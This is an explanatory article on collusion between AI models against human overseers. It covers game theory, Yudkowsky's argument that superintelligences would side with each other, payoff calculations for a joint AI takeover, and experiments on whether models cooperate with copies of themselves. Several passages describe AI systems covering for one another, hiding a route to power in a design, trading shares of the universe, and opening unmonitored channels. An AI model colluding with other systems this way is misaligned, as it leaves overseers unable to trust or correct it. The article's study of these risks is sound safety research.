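# Collusion between AI models against human overseers, and whether a less capable overseer can detect it

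## What collusion between AI systems means

Collusion between AI models is coordination that serves the models' own aims and defeats the purpose for which people deployed them. AI safety researchers study it mainly because people who cannot check an AI system's work themselves can ask other AI systems to check it, and this helps only if the systems do not collude.

An overseer is the person or institution that must decide whether to rely on what the models say or do. In the simplest arrangement, the overseer asks one model for a plan and asks others to criticise it. The overseer needs the critics because of a capability gap, meaning that the models can work out things the overseer cannot. Much safety research uses arrangements like this. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out that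 several promising safety methods rely on models not cooperating with each other. One example is adversarial training, in which one system searches for inputs that make another fail.

Suppose an overseer asks ten models whether a design for a chemical plant is safe, and all ten answer yes. They might agree because the design is safe, because they share the same gap in their knowledge of valves, or because somebody told them to say yes. They might also have their own reasons for getting the plant built and be covering for one another. The overseer can't tell which explanation is right from the answers alone.

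### What counts as collusion

In this definition, models coordinate when each one's choice depends on what it learns or expects of the others' choices. An aim is an outcome that a model's behaviour reliably tends toward, whether or not the model has anything like a conscious intention. Hammond and colleagues note that it may be hard to say that basic systems such as trading algorithms intend to collude, so defining aims by behaviour is safer.

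Much of the coordination between AI systems is what the overseer asked for. The AI developer Anthropic gave 45 agents (models that act on their own over many steps) a shared forum and asked them to find security holes in fifteen open-source programs. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that the group found 266, while agents working separately found 21 using about a quarter as much computation. This comparison overstates the group's advantage, because roughly half of its finds were outside the code that the separate agents were told to search. The agents in the group specialised, built tools and reviewed each other's findings, all in service of the task they had been given.

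Correlated error differs from collusion in that models make the same mistake because they are alike, without coordinating. Such errors are common. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from three rival companies. A shared blind spot may be as dangerous as collusion for the overseer of the chemical plant, but it is easier to counter, because a colluder may prepare for the overseer's next test and a model that only has a blind spot will not.

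Models may also act alike because they are obeying a common instruction. If the firm selling the design has slipped a line into the instructions of all ten models telling them to raise no doubts, the models are carrying out a human plan. Stopping it requires finding the line and the person who wrote it.

This last distinction matters for reading experiments, because researchers often produce collusion by ordering it. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, a framework for auditing groups of agents, separate the two cases with a weight λ. An agent behaves as if it were maximising

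(1 − λ)·F_n + λ·F_c,

where F_n is the objective that the group is supposed to pursue and F_c is the private objective of a coalition inside it. Collusion is "unprompted" when the instructions set λ to zero and the agents' behaviour nonetheless fits a λ above zero. Their sample of an unprompted message, sent over a private channel, is mild: one agent claims the job of copying a poster and suggests that its partner take another, so that they avoid duplicates. Two conscientious colleagues might write the same. Whether it was collusion depends on what happened to the group's result, and Nakamura and colleagues accordingly score actions as well as talk.

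### Hard cases

When two copies of a model both say that a plant with a faulty valve is safe, the cause is usually correlated error. Similarly, in one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents started at the same moment gave a branch of their code the same name, which nobody would take for collusion. But the two copies have colluded, on the definition used here, if both have identified the fault, both have the goal of getting the plant built, and each says "safe" because it expects the other to, even if they exchange no messages. The test is whether either copy would have answered differently if it had expected the other to tell the truth, and an overseer can rarely run it.

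A reviewer's leniency toward its own kind is harder to classify as collusion. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which studied models that grade medical answers, found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it. Hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about eight percent of the bias, so the judges seem to have mostly favoured a certain style of answer, not their own authorship. Findings differ across studies, though. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the bias was stronger where a judge recognised the output as its own, while *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) detected no extra preference for a model's own text beyond a general preference for text written by models.

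A reviewer that favours a plan because it likes the writing style is not colluding, even if that preference ruins the review. It would be colluding if it went easy on the plan because it expected the same favour back or wanted the plan to go through. *Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction and paraphrasing* instead defines collusion as an agent's failure to keep to its assigned role as a result of interacting with other agents, which includes a lenient reviewer whatever the reason for its leniency. That definition is reasonable for an engineer who wants fair reviews, but it groups together two problems that need different remedies. Rewording the plan can weaken a preference for its style by disguising it, but it won't change a reviewer's wish to see the plan go through.

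In the third case, ten agents sit an exam meant to measure each of them, and they pool their answers on a message board. Every score goes up, and the overseer learns nothing about any single agent. Dictionaries tend to define collusion as a secret agreement, which would exclude this case if anyone could read the board. *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) leaves secrecy out of its definition because the harm is the same without it. Under that definition, agents collude when they change their joint behaviour so that every colluder ends up better off and every victim worse off.

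That formula also fits the exam poorly, because no agent loses anything in it. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) raise this difficulty about a real incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents opened unmonitored channels to one another and the party harmed was an outside company. They therefore ask only whether the agents communicated and then acted in ways that the operator counts as harmful. The exam is a borderline case of collusion. The agents had been told to score well, but nobody told them to pool answers, and the score was valuable only as a measurement.

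### Whether the word only names cooperation that someone dislikes

Hammond and colleagues define AI collusion as unwanted cooperation, so what counts as collusion depends on whose perspective is used. If a monitoring model reports a saboteur to the human staff, their cooperation is unwanted from the saboteur's perspective. Similarly, the firms in a price cartel have solved a coordination problem from their own perspective.

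The objection is right that "collusion" is a relative term, but that doesn't make it arbitrary. The overseer's purpose is normally settled before the models act, and an outsider can often measure the damage to it. Nakamura and colleagues measure how far the group's score on its official objective falls below its normal level when a coalition deviates. They call the coalition collusive if the shortfall is at least some threshold Δ, whether or not anyone is displeased. This test requires someone who can score the outcome, and the overseer of the chemical plant consulted ten models because no human involved could do so.

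An observer cannot identify collusion from the coordination alone, and the abilities that let 45 agents divide up a search for security holes would also let them divide up a deception. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, call this the boundary problem and warn that heavy penalties on coordination could deter agents from legitimate teamwork. Developers therefore have to target the purpose of the coordination. Anthropic's guidelines for its Claude models, for instance, do not restrict cooperation in general. They instruct Claude not to collude with other AIs, or with other copies of itself, in unsafe behaviour, and to report such behaviour to the appropriate humans if asked. This approach depends on how well the model judges what is unsafe.

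### Explicit agreement and tacit coordination

Economists and lawyers distinguish explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate, from tacit collusion, in which they coordinate by watching one another. AI agents have done both in the same game. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods that they all bought at the same wholesale price, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents could communicate privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

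An overseer who stops the ten models from exchanging messages can still face tacit coordination. Hammond and colleagues doubt that the distinction between explicit and tacit coordination will hold up well for AI, because agents may communicate in ways very unlike human communication, and because two decisions can match when a common process shaped both. Rose and colleagues count watching another agent's past actions as communication, so the silent price-matching is collusion by their definition, while the two copies that only predicted each other would not be colluding.

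### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues treat collusion as one of several types of failure, which they classify by whether people want the agents to cooperate and how much the agents' objectives overlap.

Miscoordination is failure to cooperate despite a common objective. In one experiment, one model had learned the American rule for making way for ambulances, which is to pull over to the right, and another had learned the Indian rule, which is to pull over to the left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Conflict is failure to cooperate when objectives only partly overlap and cooperation would have left everyone better off. Anthropic produced conflict by telling three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language. The copies locked each other's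 accounts and killed each other's processes.

In collusion, AI systems cooperate successfully, but toward an outcome people don't want. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. Collusion and conflict may get worse, however, because they come from a clash between the agents' objectives and what people want, which greater skill doesn't remove.

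### The prisoner's dilemma

The usual reason for expecting models not to collude comes from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose two of the ten models, A and B, both know of the faulty valve and would both gain something if the plant were built. Each can stay silent or become an informant, a model that could have colluded but tells the overseer instead. The overseer rewards a lone informant well. The numbers below are payoffs, meaning how much each model gets of what it wants, with A's listed first.

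| | B stays silent | B informs |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A informs | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B stays silent, A gets 3 for silence and 5 for informing. If B informs, A gets 0 for silence and 1 for informing. Whatever B does, A does better by informing, and the same is true for B. Both therefore inform and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had stayed silent. Game theorists call silence "cooperation" and informing "defection". These terms take the models' point of view, but for the overseer, mutual defection is the good result. Mutual defection is also the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither model can gain by changing just its own choice.

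An overseer who relies on this table is assuming that the models meet only once, that they cannot make binding promises, and that the reward for informing is real and large enough. If the models meet repeatedly, the result can reverse. *On heterogeneous objectives* describes a similar game in which agents that meet every day can each cooperate for as long as the other does, which is also an equilibrium. More basically, the table fails if all ten models pursue the same outcome, because the overseer then has no competing temptations to exploit and collusion is ordinary teamwork. Hammond and colleagues allow for this case, in which the agents are "jointly misaligned".

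### Detecting, identifying and acting

People who talk about solving collusion may have any of three tasks in mind, and success at one can leave the others untouched.

Detection means determining whether any of the ten models are colluding. Rose and colleagues treat it as a statistical test in which the null hypothesis is that no group colludes and the alternative is that at least one does. Ten models can form 2¹⁰ − 10 − 1 = 1,013 different groups of two or more, and a test may show that there is collusion without showing which group is responsible. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best in every situation and think there probably isn't one, since the best choice would depend on how widespread the collusion is and how strong a trace it leaves.

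Identifying which models are honest is a separate problem from detecting collusion. An honest model tells the overseer what it believes to be true, including about other models. Suppose nine models call the plant safe and one calls it dangerous. The dissenter may be the only honest model, it may be honest but mistaken, or it may be a colluder trying to get a good design rejected. Proof that the other nine had been exchanging secret messages would make their assessment less credible, but it would not show that the valve is faulty, because colluders can tell the truth when it suits them.

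An overseer who knows neither of these things can act safely only by choosing a course that turns out tolerably even if all ten models are colluding. The overseer might first build a small pilot plant, or look for an independent check, meaning a test of the claim that does not rely on any suspected model. *On heterogeneous objectives* describes a general rule of this kind. If one part of a system pursues X and another pursues Y, designers should assume that together they will pursue some mixture of X and Y, and should never count on their rivalry to produce a third thing. The essay doubts that the rule is needed for systems trained by the usual methods, which adjust a model to do well on the current cases and do not reward it for giving up performance now to influence what comes later. Following the rule also means losing information, because an overseer who trusts none of the ten models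 must do without whatever they know about the plant that no affordable test can confirm.

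## The argument that advanced AI systems would side with each other

An overseer who cannot judge an AI system's plan might hope that rival systems will expose its flaws. *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, an essay on ways that advanced AI might turn out safe, calls this hope "AI checks and balances" and compares the overseer to an eight-year-old who has to hire somebody to run a company. The child can't assess the candidates but may be able to get them to criticise each other, which would leave the child much less to verify. The Foresight Institute's book *Gaming the Future* predicts that a variety of AI systems will restrain one another in the way the US constitution's checks and balances restrain politicians. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a reply to the book, points out that the constitution works only because politicians can collude only to a limited extent.

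### Yudkowsky's argument

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the hope in 2022, in a list of 43 points about why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Points 34 and 35 concern superintelligences, meaning AI systems that far exceed people at almost every kind of thinking. Suppose that twenty of them exist, that each has a different goal, and that none of them cares about people. Yudkowsky expects the twenty to cooperate with each other and not with humanity. His argument has four premises:

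1. Each system gets more of what it wants if the systems cooperate than if they oppose each other.
2. A party can join such a deal only if it can predict the other parties or verify their commitments.
3. The systems can predict or verify one another.
4. Humans can do neither, because they cannot reason reliably about the code of a superintelligence.

If all four are true, the natural equilibrium includes the AI systems and leaves the humans out. This doesn't require the systems to have similar goals, be loyal to other machines or dislike people. Nor could humans easily fix the problem by learning to predict the systems. People with that much insight could bargain with a single system, or build one they knew would cooperate, so they would have no use for a set of rivals.

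In Yudkowsky's example, an overseer asks one AI to design molecular machinery and another to check the design. Unknown to the overseer, the designer wants to fill the universe with staples and the checker wants to fill it with paperclips. The designer hides a route to power in the design and commits itself to giving half the universe to any checker that approves the design. The designer doesn't need to know what the checker wants, because half the universe is useful for almost any goal. The checker can report the hidden route and take whatever the humans give it, or approve the design and get half the universe. It will approve if it can verify that the commitment binds the designer.

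Yudkowsky himself says that a checker with only human intelligence could not verify this. He also describes a variant that builds the promise into the design. The machinery would contain the code for a new superintelligence that divides the universe between the two systems, and the checker could read that code before approving the design. It would then have to trust its own reading of the code instead of the designer's word.

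### Whether rivals for the universe can gain from cooperating

The designer and the checker both have goals that would use all the matter there is. Some critics conclude that their conflict is zero-sum and that any alliance between them would last only until one was strong enough to overpower the other.

The reply is that the critics have left out an outcome. While humans can still switch both systems off, the conflict can end in three ways. If the universe is worth 1 to each system and getting nothing is worth 0, the payoffs are:

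| Outcome | Designer | Checker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designer gets the universe | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The checker gets the universe | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Humans switch both off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a zero-sum or constant-sum game, the two systems' payoffs would add up to the same total in every row. Here the total is lower in the last row, so both systems have an interest in avoiding that outcome. If they get rid of the humans and toss a coin for the universe, each has an expected payoff of ½, compared with 0 for being switched off.

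The conflict is zero-sum only if the goals are exact opposites. If the checker cared only about preventing staples, it might value its own victory at 1, the designer's victory at −1 and a shutdown of both at 0. The coin toss would be worth ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0, no better than the shutdown, so the checker would have no reason to join the plot.

An overseer could try to build two systems with opposite goals. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggested something close to this in 2015 in *On heterogeneous objectives*, where two learners play a game in which one's score is the other's loss. He conceded that their objectives would not be perfectly opposed, because the two might find a way to change the setup so that both scored well, but he thought they would be opposed enough to make deals between them difficult. Opposite scores in training also don't guarantee opposite goals afterwards,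 and current methods give developers limited control over what a system ends up pursuing.

The critics reply that humans could never switch off a superintelligence. If so, the last row of the table no longer applies, and the remaining totals are constant. But the zero-sum claim then depends on humans having already lost their leverage, and an overseer without leverage would get little protection from a war between the systems. Even then, the two systems would usually prefer a settlement, since fighting uses up resources they both want. The critics have a stronger argument when they predict that the systems would later betray each other, because a system that expects betrayal has less reason to collude.

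### Whether the systems could rely on each other

The prisoner's dilemma shows that agents with a common interest can still fail to cooperate. The designer and the checker each need some assurance that the other will keep its side of the deal, and Yudkowsky expects them to get it by reasoning about each other's code.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano doubts that this will matter early on. He argues that the first highly capable systems will be messy inside, so they would have to study each other much as humans study them, by watching behaviour and using the same tools. He criticizes Yudkowsky for often identifying considerations that matter in the long run and then asserting, without argument, that they matter soon.

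*Cooperation with and between AGIs* adds that an AI's values may not exist as an explicit formula that another AI could inspect, and that one system may deceive others about the code it is running. It predicts that systems of roughly human ability will be poor at this kind of cooperation, because evolution selected humans heavily for modelling other humans, while developers have less reason to select AI systems for that skill. The agents in Anthropic's market game are some evidence against this prediction, since they matched each other's prices from public listings alone. However, matching a visible price is much easier than trusting an unfamiliar AI when the stakes are enormous.

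The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. Yudkowsky's point could be true but come too late to matter if AI systems learn to verify each other only after they have helped people find better ways to control them. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) collected the views of eight researchers at the AI company, and point 35 was among the most controversial on the list. One respondent agreed, finding it hard to imagine sufficiently intelligent systems playing any game that people intended. Another would disagree if the point applied to debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. The survey is imprecise because respondents often accepted a claim as stated while disputing how much danger followed from it, and it didn't score the two separately.

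Yudkowsky's and Christiano's forecasting records don't settle the matter either. In the discussion of *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026*, which reassesses Yudkowsky's list, one commenter judges that Christiano has predicted AI progress more accurately, but not by a huge margin.

### Whether an AI would rather ally with humans

The designer, the checker and humanity are three parties, and the payoffs above don't require the two AI systems to side with each other. The checker could instead expose the designer and collect a reward from the humans.

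Humans even have some advantages over other AIs as partners for an AI system. AI systems can talk to people about as easily as to each other, at least for now, and people can put an offer into a contract that a court will enforce. Conspirators who plan to break the law and deceive everyone cannot rely on courts, and their plan gives them good reason to doubt each other. Revolutionaries who have overthrown a legal order often turn on one another for the same reason. *AI rights for human safety* proposes strengthening what humans can offer by giving AI systems economic rights, so that deals between people and AIs are stable.

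This may not be enough, for several reasons. Humans may never make a serious offer, even if it would be rational. They may be unable to tell which of two systems is lying when each accuses the other, or which proposed safeguard would really leave humans in charge. The conspirators might also manage without promises if they could arrange for each to keep enough power after the takeover to punish any that cheated. Human bargaining power may not last either. One objection in the discussion of *AI rights for human safety* is that within perhaps ten to thirty years machines will do everything better and more cheaply than people, leaving people little to trade.

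Yudkowsky's argument also assumes that none of the systems cares about people. If some do, even imperfectly, they could form their own coalition around that shared interest, and their ability to verify each other would then help humanity. Millidge (2026) makes the related argument that a stable spread of power among many AI systems is more likely than the dominance of one, and he counts coalition-building among the systems as a corrective mechanism.

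How reassuring this is depends on whether the systems share the same flaws. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* describes a hypothetical in which a huge number of AIs have equal bargaining power, and each one's values approximate human values with independent random mistakes. The mistakes would cancel out, so the AIs' consensus would match what people want. But the essay calls it wildly optimistic to expect mostly independent mistakes, and researchers have found correlated errors across rival companies' models, which supports that doubt.

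### What humans would have to offer

A simple calculation shows how large a reward an AI would need to be offered to turn down a conspiracy. Suppose two AIs can attempt a joint takeover that succeeds with probability q. If it succeeds, they draw lots and the winner takes all the world's future resources, which are worth 1. If it fails, both get nothing. Each AI's expected payoff from the attempt is therefore q/2.

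With q = 0.6, each AI system expects 0.3. To win one of them over, humans must offer something it values at more than 0.3, and it must believe they will keep their promise. If it thinks there is only a 50 percent chance that they will, a promised share s of all resources is worth s/2 to it, so humans would have to promise more than 60 percent.

These figures assume that twice the resources are worth twice as much, which is plausible for an AI that wants as many staples as possible. An AI that wants to keep running, or to finish some limited project, would value each additional unit of resources less than the last. If it values a share x of all resources at √x, then 9 percent is worth √0.09 = 0.3 to it, the same as the lottery, so it would prefer any credible offer above 9 percent.

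Diminishing returns also make lotteries less attractive, so the conspirators would do better to agree on an even split. Each would then have an expected utility of 0.6 × √½, or about 0.42, and humans would have to offer more than 18 percent. The table gives the smallest winning offer for three kinds of AI, assuming the AI is sure the humans will honor it.

| How the AI values a share x | If the AIs would draw lots | If the AIs would split evenly |
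|---|---|---|
| x (no diminishing returns) | 30% | 30% |
| √x | 9% | 18% |
| fourth root of x | 0.8% | 6.5% |

Doubt about whether the humans will keep their promise can undo much of this. If the AI with the square-root values thinks they are only 50 percent likely to keep it, their offer beats the lottery only if ½√s > 0.3. They must then promise more than 36 percent, four times what they would need to promise if the AI fully trusted them. For an AI with fourth-root values, the same doubt would multiply the required share by sixteen. The stronger the diminishing returns, the more humans gain by making their promises believable rather than large.

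The weaker AI also has less to gain from colluding if it expects to be betrayed later. Suppose the two AIs can't bind themselves to a fair lottery, and the stronger would win a fight over the spoils nine times in ten. The weaker then expects only 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 from the takeover, so humans could win it over by offering a little over 6 percent, even without diminishing returns. Humans could offer even less to a member of a larger conspiracy, since twenty equal partners drawing lots would expect 0.03 each. But winning over one of the twenty helps only if the others can't succeed without it.

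None of these shares is small in absolute terms. Even 1 percent of all future resources would be an extraordinary promise for a government to make, and it is hard to see how a company could make it at all. But an AI with very steep diminishing returns might settle for something a few individuals could provide, such as a large sum of money.

### Two nations and a tribe

One version of the argument does not require superintelligences that read each other's code. In it, two industrial nations that are old enemies arrive in the territory of a pre-industrial tribe. Neither has any particular quarrel with the tribe. A clever member of the tribe knows the land, so she offers each nation help against the other in return for protection, and either nation would gain by accepting.

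But between her visits, the two nations' envoys meet constantly to argue about borders, trade and the division of the territory. One side hints at her offer to score a point in some other dispute. The other side suspects a trap and prepares for it, which makes her help less valuable. It then makes the first side a counter-offer bigger than anything the tribe could match. The nations settle at the tribe's expense, though they still hate each other as much as before.

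The tribe loses in this story because it so rarely gets to negotiate. The two nations can revise their terms many times for each conversation that either has with the tribe. Each revision gives them another chance to protect their own interests, and the tribe's interests are gradually lost because it isn't there to defend them.

The analogy holds to the extent that AI systems communicate with each other faster and more fully than with their overseer. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* predicts that they will exchange internal representations directly rather than in words, and will take seconds to complete negotiations that people would find too slow to be worth starting. The overseer of the chemical plant, who receives ten short verdicts, is in a position similar to the tribe's.

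But humans build AI systems, whereas the tribe didn't build the two nations. An overseer can choose which systems to consult, what each one learns and whether they can communicate. Developers can also run a model so that it answers one request and keeps no memory of it, which prevents it from refining a deal over repeated interactions. These large differences suggest that the analogy applies best to long-running agents that developers have allowed to communicate freely.

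The history of colonisation is also more complicated than the story. Colonial powers repeatedly fought each other, and indigenous peoples who chose different allies met different fates. But few of those peoples ended up better off for having been colonised, so conflict between these powers did little to protect them.

*Cooperation with and between AGIs* uses some gentler comparisons. Cats are very good at getting humans to feed them, pet them and pay for their medical care, but humans also coordinate to spay them, and cats can't influence that decision. The Amish, a religious minority in North America, bargain more successfully with a more powerful society. They negotiate lower medical fees by promising not to sue, and the promise is credible because an Amish community will reliably expel a member who starts a lawsuit. Their example supports the result of the calculation above, that a weaker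 party can get good terms if the stronger one believes its promises.

### The assumptions behind the argument

Christiano complained in 2015 that the case for inevitable collusion rested on many unstated assumptions. *On heterogeneous objectives* tries to make the case as strongly as possible, using two agents that can each steal a cookie every day. A successful theft is worth 1 to the thief. If the other agent intervenes, the intervener gets 1 and the thief gets −2. It seems that neither agent would ever steal a cookie, since the other would always gain by intervening.

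This reassurance is fragile because the agents may find ways to cooperate. If they can make binding commitments, each can promise to let the other steal unless the other interferes with its own thefts. If they can't, meeting every day can sustain the same arrangement. A designer who lets them meet only once must still worry that they can see each other's reasoning, communicate through something they both observe, or simulate one another. Christiano compares the designer to someone relying on a system that badly wants the cookie and can't quite jump high enough to reach it.

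His doubt that ordinary training would produce such agents rests on a guarantee about gradient descent, the usual method, in which a program repeatedly makes small changes to a model to improve its performance. Let Bᵢ be the situation in round i, f the model's rule for responding, and ℓ its loss, a measure of how badly it did. Under certain mathematical conditions, for any fixed alternative rule f′,

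Σ ℓ(fᵢ(Bᵢ), Bᵢ) ≤ Σ ℓ(f′(Bᵢ), Bᵢ) + R(n),

where R(n) grows more slowly than the number of rounds n. In other words, the trained model does about as well, on average, as any fixed rule would have done in the same situations.

Suppose a model tolerates its partner's theft today so that the partner will tolerate its own theft tomorrow. Training compares this behavior with the rule "always stop the thief" in the situations that actually arose, including the days when the partner was tolerating the model's theft. The rule would have scored better in those situations, so training pushes the model toward stopping the thief. The comparison does not account for the possibility that following the rule might have ended the truce and left the model worse off.

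The guarantee holds only for convex problems, in which the program cannot get stuck at a solution that merely beats its near neighbours, and training a neural network is not a convex problem. Christiano recognised that the simplest way to perform many tasks might be a sophisticated agent with its own aims and a way of making decisions that allows collusion. He still held that designers should never count on rivalry between agents with conflicting long-term goals. So he and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether developers need to create such agents, and less about what the agents would do.

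Christiano develops this disagreement in his 2022 reply to point 35, arguing that practical proposals don't have to appeal to an AI's incentives. Developers can use gradient descent to search for a model that raises compelling objections to other models' plans. He says that to show checks and balances must fail, Yudkowsky has to establish both that AI systems will cooperate and that the checking behaviour developers can train for won't work as a check. Christiano accuses him of moving back and forth between these claims, although the argument fails if either is false. Eric Drexler, a researcher who has proposed building safe AI out of many specialised systems, likewise thinks that designers can prevent collusion, partly by using diverse critics.

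Several of the missing assumptions are now explicit. In 2022, Yudkowsky stated that the systems can verify each other's commitments and that humans cannot. The zero-sum dispute added the condition that the systems' goals are not exact opposites. More recent exchanges about alliances with humans added that each system expects to gain more from a joint takeover than from any offer people would credibly make.

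The argument makes two assumptions that nobody has yet shown to be true: that AI systems will be able to verify one another before they have given people enough help to stay in control, and that training will reliably produce systems with long-term aims that conflict with human ones. On the second assumption, the organiser of the DeepMind survey wrote about a year later that the leading language models seemed to be driven surprisingly little by consequences, given how capable they were. This is weak evidence about later models, because developers increasingly train them to pursue a goal over many steps.

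## How AI systems could trust one another without a contract

Two AI systems that agree to deceive their overseer cannot ask a court to enforce the agreement. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much enforcement matters by having six language models play the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games. When the models played only once and had no binding agreement, they consistently defected. They cooperated most when they could sign contracts that moved payoffs between them, or could hand their decisions to a mediator whose rules they knew in advance. Both arrangements require a third party that all the players already trust.

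Playing repeatedly with the same partner also helped, since a player who cheated could expect retaliation. But a conspiracy that ends in a takeover has a last round, after which the AIs may no longer need each other's goodwill. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), 25 models played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Some cooperated throughout, some never cooperated, and some cooperated until the final round and then defected.

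A colluder therefore needs another reason to expect its partner to keep its word. It might know that the partner reasons as it does, or read the partner's program, or join the partner in building a single successor to both.

### Reasoning about copies

Suppose that A and B in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier are copies of one model, each working for a different client and trying to maximise its own payoff. Mutual silence pays each of them 3 and mutual informing pays 1, while a lone informant gets 5 and its silent partner gets 0. Let p be the probability, in A's estimate, that B's choice will match A's own, whichever choice A makes. If A treats its choice as evidence about B's, it expects

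- from silence: 3p + 0(1 − p) = 3p
- from informing: 1p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p

Silence is better for A when 3p > 5 − 4p, where p is the chance of a match. This is true when p is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. If p is 90 percent, A's expected payoff is 2.7 from silence and 1.4 from informing.

An agent that counts only the effects of its choice will instead always inform, even on an exact copy of itself. B decides separately, so nothing A does can change B's choice, and whichever choice B makes, A does better by informing.

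The first way of reasoning belongs to evidential decision theory, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed, and the second to causal decision theory, which David Lewis and others defended. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) recounts that Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that two rational players who know each other to be rational should cooperate, because they will reach the same answer, like two good students doing the same sum. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this "superrationality" and held that knowing the other player thinks in a similar way is enough to justify cooperating, though many decision theorists disagree.

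Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, also recommends cooperating with an exact copy, but for another reason. The agent asks what would happen if its decision procedure produced a given choice. The copy runs the same procedure, so it must make the same choice. A correlation between their choices that arose in some other way would not be a reason to cooperate.

The 5/7 threshold depends on what A expects of a partner that doesn't match. If A assumes that such a partner will inform, A gets 1 by informing and 3p on average by staying silent, so it should stay silent when p exceeds 1/3. So an overseer who knows the payoffs and how similar the models are still can't work out whether they will cooperate.

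This kind of trust is harder in larger groups. If a plot works only if ten copies all stay silent, and each of the other nine independently matches A with probability 0.9, the chance that all nine match is 0.9⁹, or about 39 percent.

According to one argument, systems from rival developers could rely on the same reasoning if they were capable enough, because good reasoners facing the same problem converge on the same answer. Humans, who reason worse and differently, would be left out. But converging doesn't guarantee cooperation, because if the best reasoners all adopted causal decision theory, they would all inform on each other. There is some evidence that models are moving away from causal decision theory as they become more capable. Anthropic's evaluations of its Claude Opus 4.7 model, cited in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), found that more capable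 models expressed attitudes more favourable to evidential decision theory.

### Language models that believe they are alike

Kundu and colleagues tested this by having nine models play a one-round prisoner's dilemma. They told each model that the other player's decision-making was X percent similar to its own, and varied X from 0 to 100. Six models always defected at 0 percent, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent, and always cooperated at 100 percent. For the game's payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the first calculation above gives a threshold of 75 percent, and the version in which a mismatched partner defects gives 50 percent.

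Of the other three models, GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level of similarity, often reasoning as a causal decision theorist would. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time at 80 percent similarity but never at 100 percent, and the older GPT-4o chose more or less at random. In their written reasoning, the models mostly justified their choices by their own payoffs and rarely by the welfare of both players, so the cooperation looks more like self-interested calculation than loyalty to one another.

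But the calculation often rested on poor evidence. In a later test, Kundu and colleagues told five models that their similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which carry no information about how anyone will play. Only two of the models mostly disregarded the score, and even those two cooperated about 25 and 67 percent of the time when it was 100 percent. Models also greatly overestimated how similar another model's answers to very hard exam questions were to their own. A partner that planned to defect, or an overseer posing as a copy, could easily fool colluders that trust each other on this basis.

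Coordination is easier when nobody can gain from betrayal. If two suspects need the same alibi but can't discuss it, each only has to guess what the other will say. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) studied games of this kind with 301 people and 16 language models. They asked 12 open questions, such as "name a city" or "name a colour", and collected 28,800 answers from the models. The table shows how often two people, or two independent copies of the same model, gave the same answer.

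| Task | People | Copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% |
| Match the other player | 31% | 72% |
| Differ from the other player | 4% | 27% |

Much of the models' success at matching comes from a similarity that exists even when no one asks them to match. Telling a model that it faced an identical copy changed what it wrote about the other player but had little effect on the results. Copies were also much worse than people at giving different answers when they needed to, which would hamper colluders whose plan required them to take different actions.

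Telling a model that the other player is a copy of itself can even reduce cooperation. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had models play a 20-round game. Each round, each player received 10 points and chose how many to put into a shared pot, which grew by 60 percent before the players divided it. Long and Teplica told some models that the opponent was "another AI agent" and others, falsely, that it was the same model. When both players were instructed to put the common good first, GPT-4o contributed about 2.3 points less per round if told it was playing against itself. When both were instructed to put their own payoffs first, it contributed about 3 points more. Both effects shrank to half a point or less after Long and Teplica reworded the instructions and stopped repeating them every round.

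Models also do not defect by default in every study. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56 percent of the time with a fixed partner and 29 percent when partners changed. Most models cooperated more than people did in both conditions, and one, Qwen, cooperated in every round. These results may be better evidence of how developers trained particular models than of what a strategic colluder would do.

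### Programs that read each other

Unlike human conspirators, software can show a partner the code that will make its decision. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) analyses games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects.

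If both players submit this program in the prisoner's dilemma, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching programs, so the pair is an equilibrium, even though the players meet only once. This assumes that the text each program reads is the code that will run, and that nobody can change it afterwards.

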